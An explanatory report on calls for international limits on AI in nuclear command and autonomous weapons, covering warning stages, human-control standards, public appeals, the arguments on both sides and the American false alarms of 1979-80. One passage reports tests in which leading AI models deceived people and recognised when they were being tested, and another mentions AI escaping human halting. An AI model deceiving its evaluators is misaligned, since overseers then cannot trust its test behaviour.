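# Calls for International Safeguards on AI in Nuclear Weapons and Unmanned Systems

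## How AI enters nuclear command and unmanned weapons

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, plan repairs, guide drones and suggest targets. AI has no agreed definition. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), uses the term broadly for systems that can learn, predict and make decisions in ways that seem to require human intelligence. Since 2023, UN officials, the Red Cross, Nobel laureates, Pope Leo XIV and many governments have asked for international limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in unmanned systems. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Unmanned systems are vehicles or weapons with no person aboard, whether someone steers them remotely or their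 own software does.

The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate that it comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Its timing matters more than most because Russia and the United States own nearly all the warheads on high alert, according to a June 2026 report by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

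### A nuclear alert, stage by stage

A long-range missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, everything described below has to happen within that time.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after launch. Ground stations process the data and send it to warning crews in Colorado, the Pentagon's command center, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help at this stage, including comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches and flagging odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument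 rather than a missile.

**Assessment.** The crews then judge whether the signal means an attack. Welna (2017), reporting for American public radio, said they have three minutes to do so. The US uses two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a single fault is less likely to fool both. But according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, the radars detect an intercontinental missile only about 10 minutes after launch. A president under pressure might order a launch before then. Better software cannot shorten the wait, because the missile first has to fly into the radar's view.

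AI could combine the sensor data with records of earlier launches and with intelligence on how ready the other side's forces are. Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official on the US Joint Staff, discusses this use in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the present semi-automated process, though the essay gives no error rates for either. Agahi worries that software may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to distinguish an attack from a test. A model that merges the infrared and radar data before anyone has looked at them separately could also undo the independence that makes two sources worth having.

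**Consultation.** Officers bring progressively more senior people into an emergency conference and add the president if the warning holds up. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would likely brief the strike options from a binder known as the Black Book. AI would enter here as a decision-support system, software that proposes assessments, targets or actions for a person to approve. Long describes how its role could gradually grow. The binder's pages move to a tablet, the tablet is linked to databases, the software begins to provide information the president has not requested, and eventually it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step looks reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk.

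In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no one else has to agree. Some analysts estimate that, after subtracting the time needed for mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and choose. That estimate is for the tightest case, launch on warning, which means launching a nuclear reply after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. US policy permits this but does not require it. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the president could also "ride out" the attack and reply later with the second-strike force, the weapons that a state expects to survive a first attack. In a slower crisis, leaders might have days or weeks to decide.

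AI could in principle make the decision to launch itself. National pledges of human control are mainly meant to prevent this. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated launch system, Perimeter, in case it lost its leaders. Long expects automated launch to tempt rulers who fear losing the ability to retaliate and who trust neither a successor nor their generals.

To order a nuclear launch, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon's command center sends a coded order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. AI could find new routes for that order if an attack had cut the usual ones, a use Long rates as fairly safe. If a missile failed on launch, software could also work out within moments whether another should take over its target and redesign the strike accordingly, a more ambitious use that Long places near the dangerous end of the scale.

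### What nuclear forces are known to use

Published accounts seem to contradict each other on whether AI is already in NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Five months later, in February 2026, participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable assumed that parts of NC3 contained AI. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of NC3. For instance, the US agency that analyzes satellite images uses machine learning to handle the volume, and planners rely on those images for both nuclear and conventional targets. This work is part of NC3's planning function under a wide definition but only adjacent to NC3 under a narrow one.

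For the United States, the documented items are mostly projects under development:

- In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to cut down false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude.
- In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for an AI interface to the maintenance data of its Minuteman III missiles, which lies scattered across some 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.
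- In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI that merges radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice sets a maximum delay of five seconds and prefers two.

None of these shows AI in use in the operational warning chain today. The September request may not be mainly about nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links it to missile defense in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran, while Agahi treats it as relevant to nuclear early warning. Both readings are plausible because some warning radars serve both purposes.

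AI can also enter nuclear command indirectly. The Pentagon plans to connect NC3 to its joint command network, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that this network relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information. A nuclear commander could then depend on AI output even if the nuclear system itself contained no AI.

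Beyond this point, the public case rests on inference. Dumbacher, who worked on US nuclear policy in government, writes that most current upgrades replace analog equipment with digital, and that the exceptions are "likely" in planning, intelligence integration or early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, arguing from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. Contracts are better evidence of intent and spending than of what warning crews see on their screens.

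In the absence of clear official statements from China, SIPRI (2026) relied on technical journals, media and industry reports to conclude that AI enhances the country's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance functions. The claim that China's military uses AI for surveillance is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that AI feeds into its nuclear warning or launch procedures is an inference. There is even less evidence for Russia. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) asserts that all nine nuclear-armed states are building faster and more opaque systems, but for Russia it lists hypersonic missiles and counterspace weapons, which shorten warning time but are not examples of AI in nuclear command. The safest general statement is that AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, as The News (2026) reported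 from SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

### Inside an unmanned weapon

A strike drone follows a shorter chain of steps. It navigates by satellite positioning or, where jamming blocks that, by matching its camera view to a stored map. It recognizes possible targets, usually with software that labels shapes in the image as a truck, a tank or a person, and tracks an object as it moves. Then a person or software selects which object to strike, and the weapon attacks.

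Software can take over any of these functions and leave the others to people. Governments dispute the legal definition of an autonomous weapon system, but here it means one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Many military drones do not meet this definition, including some that use a lot of AI. A pilot may steer the aircraft from a distant base and fire its missiles. A drone may fly itself to an area and then wait for instructions. An operator may mark a vehicle on a screen and let the software steer the last few hundred meters after the radio link fails. This last drone does not meet the definition because a person chose the target, even though the machine tracks and attacks it.

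Some autonomous weapons use no AI, the Turkish news outlet Anews notes. A warship's anti-missile gun can use radar and a few fixed conditions to fire at anything that approaches fast enough on a threatening course. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives at a radar that is transmitting. Neither needs machine learning, and both can strike without anyone approving the particular target. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

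Weapons are hard to classify from the outside because two with the same airframe can differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval. Public information often does not establish how large a part a person played in a given attack.

### Three kinds of software, three kinds of failure

Fixed rules are instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, like the conditions for the ship's gun. They fail in situations the engineer did not foresee, such as a friendly aircraft flying the wrong course. But the same input produces the same mistake each time, and an investigator can find the instruction that caused it.

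A trained classifier learns to distinguish categories from labeled examples. It may tell tanks from trucks far better than any rule a person could write, but it can make serious errors on inputs that differ from its training data or that an enemy has altered to deceive it, and still assign them a high confidence score. This method is difficult to apply to nuclear warning because nobody has ever recorded an intercontinental nuclear attack, so a model has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations. Dumbacher calls good training data for early warning "a notable challenge".

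Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what comes next. They can state falsehoods fluently, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change their answers. Shanahan judged in 2025 that they were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since, but his other concern applies regardless of their quality. An analyst might use one to draft a summary, the summary might shape a wider assessment, and the leaders who read that assessment might never learn that a language model was involved.

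### Who controls the machine

Three terms recur in debates on these systems. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each action before the system takes it, as when a drone operator has to authorize each missile. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as when a sailor watches a ship's gun engage incoming missiles, ready to override it. **Meaningful human control** is a disputed standard under which the person must have the information, time and authority to make a real decision. On most readings, an officer would meet it by studying the live image, knowing who else is nearby and being free to refuse. Approving a long list of computer-generated targets at a few seconds each probably would not meet it, even though the officer is formally in the loop.

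Requiring human approval does nothing by itself to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Governments also have not settled what the three phrases mean. SIPRI found limited clarity on their definitions and said the lack of a shared understanding hinders new standards. The Pentagon's September request calls for one piece of software to support analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and automated work, so the human role would depend on how a unit sets up and staffs the system.

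### The law and the forums

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already applies to any weapon, with or without AI. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change. Proportionality is the hardest of these to hand to software, because it requires judging value and context as well as identifying objects correctly.

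States discuss new rules in several forums, each with its own way of making decisions. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopts draft resolutions by majority vote and sends them to the full Assembly. According to UNODA, the Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI this way in December 2024. These resolutions do not bind states.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They can create binding law but decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support.

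Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection, and the recognized nuclear powers agree to work toward disarmament. The parties hold review conferences roughly every five years, where they customarily seek consensus. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It bans nuclear weapons outright for its members, who can amend it by a two-thirds vote.

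## What the public statements warn of and ask for

Calls for limits on autonomous weapons began well before the current alarm about AI. Maigné, in *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer Moment’*, recalls a 2013 report in which the human rights expert Christof Heyns argued that an armed force that removes people from the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop". In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They expected such weapons to become cheap and common because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials.

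Since 2023, the best-known appeals have come from heads of institutions and governments. Most are about either weapons that choose their own targets or the command of nuclear forces, and only a few cover both.

### Appeals about autonomous weapons

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal on October 5, 2023. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* proposes banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Guterres and Spoljaric also describe the targeting of people by machines as a moral line. The restrictions would limit where, when and for how long a weapon operates, what it may strike and with how much force, and would require that someone be able to supervise it and switch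 it off in time. They asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

One sentence goes much further than the rest. Its example of an unpredictable weapon is any autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning, which it describes as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Taken literally, this would ban every autonomous weapon that picks targets with a trained image classifier. But engineers can freeze a classifier after training and install the same copy in every drone, and it will not rewrite itself in flight. The ICRC was more careful in a statement to the First Committee. It objected to software that writes its own rules and that nobody can explain, and treated software that might keep changing over time as worse still. The difference matters for a treaty because a ban on all machine learning would cover most modern target recognition, while a ban on software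 that keeps learning in the field might cover very little.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on August 25, 2026, four months before their deadline, with no negotiations under way. This time, in the text the ICRC published, they asked governments to start negotiating. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which implies that nobody has crossed it yet. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, took the same view that day in the United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026). He knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon targeting people, though he saw events moving that way. He added that armed forces had long used autonomous weapons such as ships' defenses, and that these had caused casualties among combatants.

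The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, but only restrict those that target objects, even if there are people inside. Its red line is therefore narrower than a rule that no machine may kill without a person's approval.

Guterres's own speeches are blunter. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on July 6, 2026, he called lethal autonomous weapons "killer robots", morally repugnant and politically unacceptable, and said that international law must ban them. The full text, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, shows that he was talking about machines that take a life "without human control and judgment", which leaves room for weapons under some form of human control. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*,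 he wanted human control and judgment preserved "in every use of force", which, read strictly, would also rule out a ship's automatic gun. Gisel told reporters in August that the joint appeal seeks to ban only the most dangerous autonomous weapons, though someone listening to Guterres could easily conclude that the UN wants to ban them all.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose country was fighting a drone war, addressed the General Assembly on September 24, 2025. He called the present arms race the most destructive in history because it includes AI. He expected that drones would soon attack infrastructure and people with nobody involved except the few who control the AI. He asked for global rules on AI in weapons, which he called "just as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons" (President of Ukraine, *Speech by the President During the General Debate*, 2025). He also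 feared that someone would build a simple drone carrying a nuclear warhead, but he did not mention nuclear command.

In the same speech, Zelensky announced that Ukraine would open up arms exports and told the delegates that "weapons decide who survives". This can be consistent with his request, because a government under attack can want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to give up its weapons before its enemy does.

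Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Vatican, 2026). Presenting it, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen the strong word deliberately (Vatican, 2026). He meant more than taking AI out of weapons. He wanted it "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion or death", as quoted by PPC Land, and at the launch he also spoke of algorithms that block people's access to health care and jobs. On weapons, he focuses mainly on the decision to go to war. He writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and so weaken the principle that armed force is a last resort. Nuclear disarmament is his model for what should happen to AI.

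### Statements about nuclear command

The most detailed text on nuclear weapons is the Rome Declaration of July 2026. More than 200 people met at the Pope's summer residence to prepare it, although the Nobel laureates usually get the credit. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, lists religious leaders, nuclear weapons researchers and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) was one of the groups behind the meeting, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026).

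In 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), which asks states for more dialogue on AI. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the declaration from the Rome meeting a year later, asks for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain meaningful human control. It adds that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch.

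They do not define "reckless". IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. Under a wide definition of nuclear command, that would ban the software that sorts satellite images for planners, and perhaps maintenance tools too. Leaving "reckless" undefined avoids this problem. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments turn it into rules.

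Several of the other requests would help even if no AI were involved. The participants want nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own forces for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. They also want lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. These may be the most useful items in the text, because a president with hours to decide can have people check the software's output. The participants also ask for a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI development and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves fully automatically unless people can monitor and halt them, but they do not mention autonomous weapons.

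On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a declaration. They warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*. AI is a side issue in the declaration. Its signatories would object to nuclear weapons even if command systems worked perfectly, because they reject nuclear deterrence itself as a fallacy, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*.

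Individual governments have used stronger language. At one session of the First Committee, more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings. Mozambique said there that decision-support algorithms "now permeate early-warning and command systems". The public record does not support this claim, as it consists mostly of American projects still under development.

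Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers both subjects. On October 20, 2026, he told reporters that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. He asks for a forum where governments, companies and researchers can meet, and for voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI, which is less than the others ask for. Earlier in the year, he argued in Beijing for pragmatic dialogue because a major global convention was unlikely in the short term, Yang reported for the South China Morning Post. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France help fund UNIDIR's new AI center, which may help explain why he does not ask for more.

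| Speaker | Date | Danger named | Safeguard asked for | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres and Spoljaric | October 5, 2023; renewed August 25, 2026 | Machines targeting people; unpredictable weapons; easier resort to war | Treaty banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest | Unmanned weapons |
| Zelensky | September 24, 2025 | AI arms race; autonomous drones, including in the hands of terrorists and cartels | Global rules on AI in weapons | Unmanned weapons (nuclear only as a drone's warhead) |
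| Guterres, Security Council | September 2025 | Algorithms deciding who lives and dies | Ban on weapons without human control by 2026; human decisions on nuclear use | Both |
| Pope Leo XIV | Signed May 15, 2026; released May 25 | War made easier and less subject to human control | "Disarming" AI; a global effort to regulate it | Unmanned weapons (nuclear disarmament as a model) |
| Guterres, Geneva | July 6, 2026 | Machines taking lives without human control | Ban under international law | Unmanned weapons |
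| Rome Declaration | July 16, 2026 | AI shortening or replacing human judgment in a nuclear crisis; AI race | Treaty against "reckless integration"; fail-safe reviews; lower alert levels; AI slowdown | Nuclear command |
| Geiss | October 20, 2026 | Shrinking human judgment; misuse by armed groups | International forum; voluntary industry guidelines | Both |
| 75 nuclear-ban states | December 4, 2026 | AI raising nuclear risks | Human control in nuclear-armed states | Nuclear command |

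Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes Guterres as saying in September 2025 that until nuclear weapons are gone, any decision to use them "must rest with humans – not machines".

### What "threat to humanity" bundles together

Together, these warnings contain at least five separate claims. Some could be true and others false, and evidence that tests one is often useless for testing another.

**Accidental nuclear war.** The fear is that leaders start a war none of them wanted because software raised a false alarm or gave them bad information too fast to check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a less obvious route, in which an algorithm gives commanders under pressure a list of responses that might leave out the more creative options a person would have thought of. Researchers can test parts of this by studying records of past false alarms, which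 show who caught the error and how, and by running experiments to measure how often trained officers accept a wrong warning from a machine.

Nobody can measure the risk of accidental nuclear war directly, because there has never been one. IPPNW attributes almost 80 years of survival to luck. That may be right, but a low risk could have produced the same record. If the risk were a constant 3.7% a year, the world would have about a 5% chance of going 80 years without an accidental nuclear war (0.963 to the power of 80 is about 0.05). If it were one in 10,000 a year, the record would look the same. A few more decades without such a war would not show whether AI had doubled or halved the risk, so the evidence has to come from the parts of the system, such as sensors, software and crews.

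The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many governments and campaigners at a UN meeting that year argued that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed judgment, which makes unintended escalation more likely. War games could test this by varying only the time players have. Guterres, Spoljaric and Leo argue that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers seem to face less danger. This is harder to test. Researchers could compare how often governments use force before and after they buy drones, but governments may buy drones because they already expect to fight.

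Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants clear limits on military AI but told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war are still lacking. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned a November 2026 forum that fast processing could compress decision times, but acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately. If software saves ten minutes of analysis, leaders can act ten minutes sooner or use the time to think, which might even slow a crisis down. War games could help show which they choose.

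Unmanned weapons can also raise nuclear dangers even when nuclear command uses no AI. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. Zelensky told the General Assembly about an operation in which cheap drones destroyed or damaged dozens of Russian strategic bombers, which Russia also relies on to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, but one case is weak evidence of what would happen after another such attack.

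Zelensky said that tens of thousands of people now know how to kill professionally with drones, and asked what would happen once small terrorist groups and cartels could get every type of drone. There is some evidence that armed groups want AI's help, though it doesn't show that they have built a working weapon with it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group in Houthi-held northern Yemen had tried to use its Claude model in place of software engineers to build guidance and control systems for drones and missiles, according to ČT24's *Nedopusťme, aby stroje rozhodovaly o zabíjení lidí, zní z OSN*.

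Zelensky's evidence comes mostly from drones that people steer. He said simple drones had created "dead zones" dozens of kilometers wide, so far without AI. If each small drone needs a trained pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. Software that finds its own targets would remove that limit. Investigators could look for signs of autonomy, such as attacks with far more drones than operators or target-recognition software in the wreckage. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about drones that people steer.

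**Loss of control over AI.** Geiss mostly uses "losing control" to mean that people give up decisions bit by bit. AI is entering so many areas, he said, that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". According to UA.News' *UNIDIR director warns machine warfare is approaching*, he fears this for military processes as a whole, not only for individual weapons. Armed forces could test whether operators still check the software's recommendations by slipping in known errors and counting how many they catch. They could also look in their own logs for how long operators spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one, but a near-perfect approval rate would prove little, since operators would also approve nearly everything from excellent software.

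The Rome participants also worried that AI systems could develop beyond anyone's ability to halt them. Two weeks later, Clarke reports, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva meeting that leading models had shown in tests that they could deceive people and recognize when they were being tested, according to Common Dreams. If a model can recognize a test, its good behavior during the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a command post. These findings are not about military systems, however. A deceptive model would need a way to reach the weapons or the people who control them to start a nuclear war, and the demands for human control are meant to prevent that.

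**Some people object to autonomous weapons because they think it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill.** Experiments cannot show whether they are right, and surveys can only measure how many people agree. If trials showed that a machine mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers did, someone who objects to the weapons because of their errors should prefer the machine, but someone who objects to a machine deciding that a person dies would have no reason to change their mind. Leo seems to hold the second view when he writes that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation".

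The moral claim may seem inconsistent, because the ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons that target vehicles, and a vehicle's crew die just as surely as a soldier on foot. A defender can reply that a weapon built to target people has to reduce a human being to a pattern of data. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanization", a phrase that also appears in Global Issues' *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2025). This reply is coherent, but it will not persuade people who care mainly about how many die.

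Speakers often mix the moral claim with factual ones. At the November forum, the Italian politician Laura Boldrini said that a machine cannot distinguish a civilian from a combatant or an adult from a child. The claim about age is too strong, because software can estimate age from an image with a measurable error rate. Telling a civilian from a combatant is harder, since it can depend on whether someone is surrendering or why they are carrying a rifle. The ICRC's more careful legal argument is that it is difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against a person would not carry a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. Good results in realistic trials would weaken that argument but not the moral one.

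### The case against new global rules

Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the American weapons maker Anduril, agrees that autonomous weapons are a scary idea, but he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025 that a weapon with no intelligence is a lot scarier. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", not between smart weapons and no weapons. A buried mine will blow up a school bus as readily as a tank, while a weapon that could recognize the bus could spare it. If Luckey is right, a ban would lead to the deaths of some civilians whom the technology would have saved. He has an interest in this conclusion because he sells such weapons, but that does not make the argument wrong.

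The choice Luckey presents leaves out guided missiles whose targets a person picks. These are smart weapons, and the joint appeal would not restrict them. His case is stronger where an enemy jams the radio link, because a commander might then have to choose between a drone that finds its own target and an artillery barrage.

Civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, not just the accuracy of each one. ČT24 says military AI lets armies hit far more targets a day, more accurately and with fewer deaths, but gives no figures. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes by making targets easier to find, civilian deaths would rise by half. Common Dreams cites an Israeli intelligence source who said that AI target selection in Gaza put the emphasis on "quantity and not quality". Officers still ordered those attacks, so this is evidence about decision-support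 systems rather than autonomous weapons, but the same calculation applies to both.

The US government objects to global regulation of AI in general. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for advanced AI, because such rules would destroy its potential. He also said "we have to be careful". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, under the previous administration, a White House official said autonomous systems should not get near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Washington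 therefore objects mainly to who makes the rules and whether they are binding, since its officials have repeatedly endorsed human control.

A better argument for this position than the one Trump gave is that a treaty constrains only the governments that obey it. Gisel acknowledged that some weapons can work either by remote control or autonomously, which complicates any rule. If a rival can switch between the two without inspectors noticing, a government that complies gives up a capability and gets nothing in return. This objection does not depend on AI's economic benefits, and answering it would require a way to check compliance.

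Opponents can also point out that the law of war already applies. Guterres and Spoljaric accept this in their 2023 appeal, but they want new rules because governments can disagree about how it applies to autonomous weapons. Governments that cannot agree on what the existing law means may not agree on a stricter text either. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticizes the "ban or bust" debate partly for this reason. States may agree on more than they realize, and treating a ban as the only success could hide smaller steps they would accept.

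Other critics think the proposed safeguards are too weak. Nick Mottern, who co-coordinates a campaign for a treaty against armed drones, told Inter Press Service that every military will claim a human is in ultimate control, even when AI has found the target, chosen the weapon and given that person everything needed to approve the kill. He wants to remove weapons from all drones. Doing so would avoid the argument over what counts as human control, and inspectors could check for a weapon more easily than for a software setting. But countries like Ukraine would have to give up the most. By Zelensky's account, Ukraine used sea drones to push what was left of the Russian navy into remote bays.

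## Case histories of false nuclear alarms and misdirected automated weapons

The case for keeping people in nuclear command rests largely on a few false alarms that people caught. The American ones are the best documented because the government has declassified much of the record.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The screens were displaying a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system. The false warning went automatically from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado to the Pentagon's command center and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

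Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that a White House aide forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. The screen showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and detected none. Infrared satellites also showed no launches. An emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

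Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo was written closer to the event, but he had a reason to be reassuring.

The NORAD false alarm that is the standard example of human error in nuclear warning may not have been caused by human error. In popular accounts, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "inexplicably" moved to the regular display. After four months of investigation,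 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The cause of the 1980 alarms is better understood. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in a communications device began replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

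On May 28, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On June 3, at 2:26 a.m., it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes they had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after SAC's first warning, the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles. It later displayed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

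Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, write that the crews disbelieved the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that officers recognized the error within two or three minutes. The alert still took 33 minutes to end. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered a survival procedure in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

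Three days later it happened again, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Engineers had added software to catch the error, but the software missed it. Bomber crews started their engines a second time.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, because starting an engine is many steps short of an attack. GAO, the congressional audit office, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be right, since a bomber that takes off for its own protection is a premature reaction but can still turn back. The senators worried instead that crews busy hunting for the source of bad data might have mishandled a real attack that followed.

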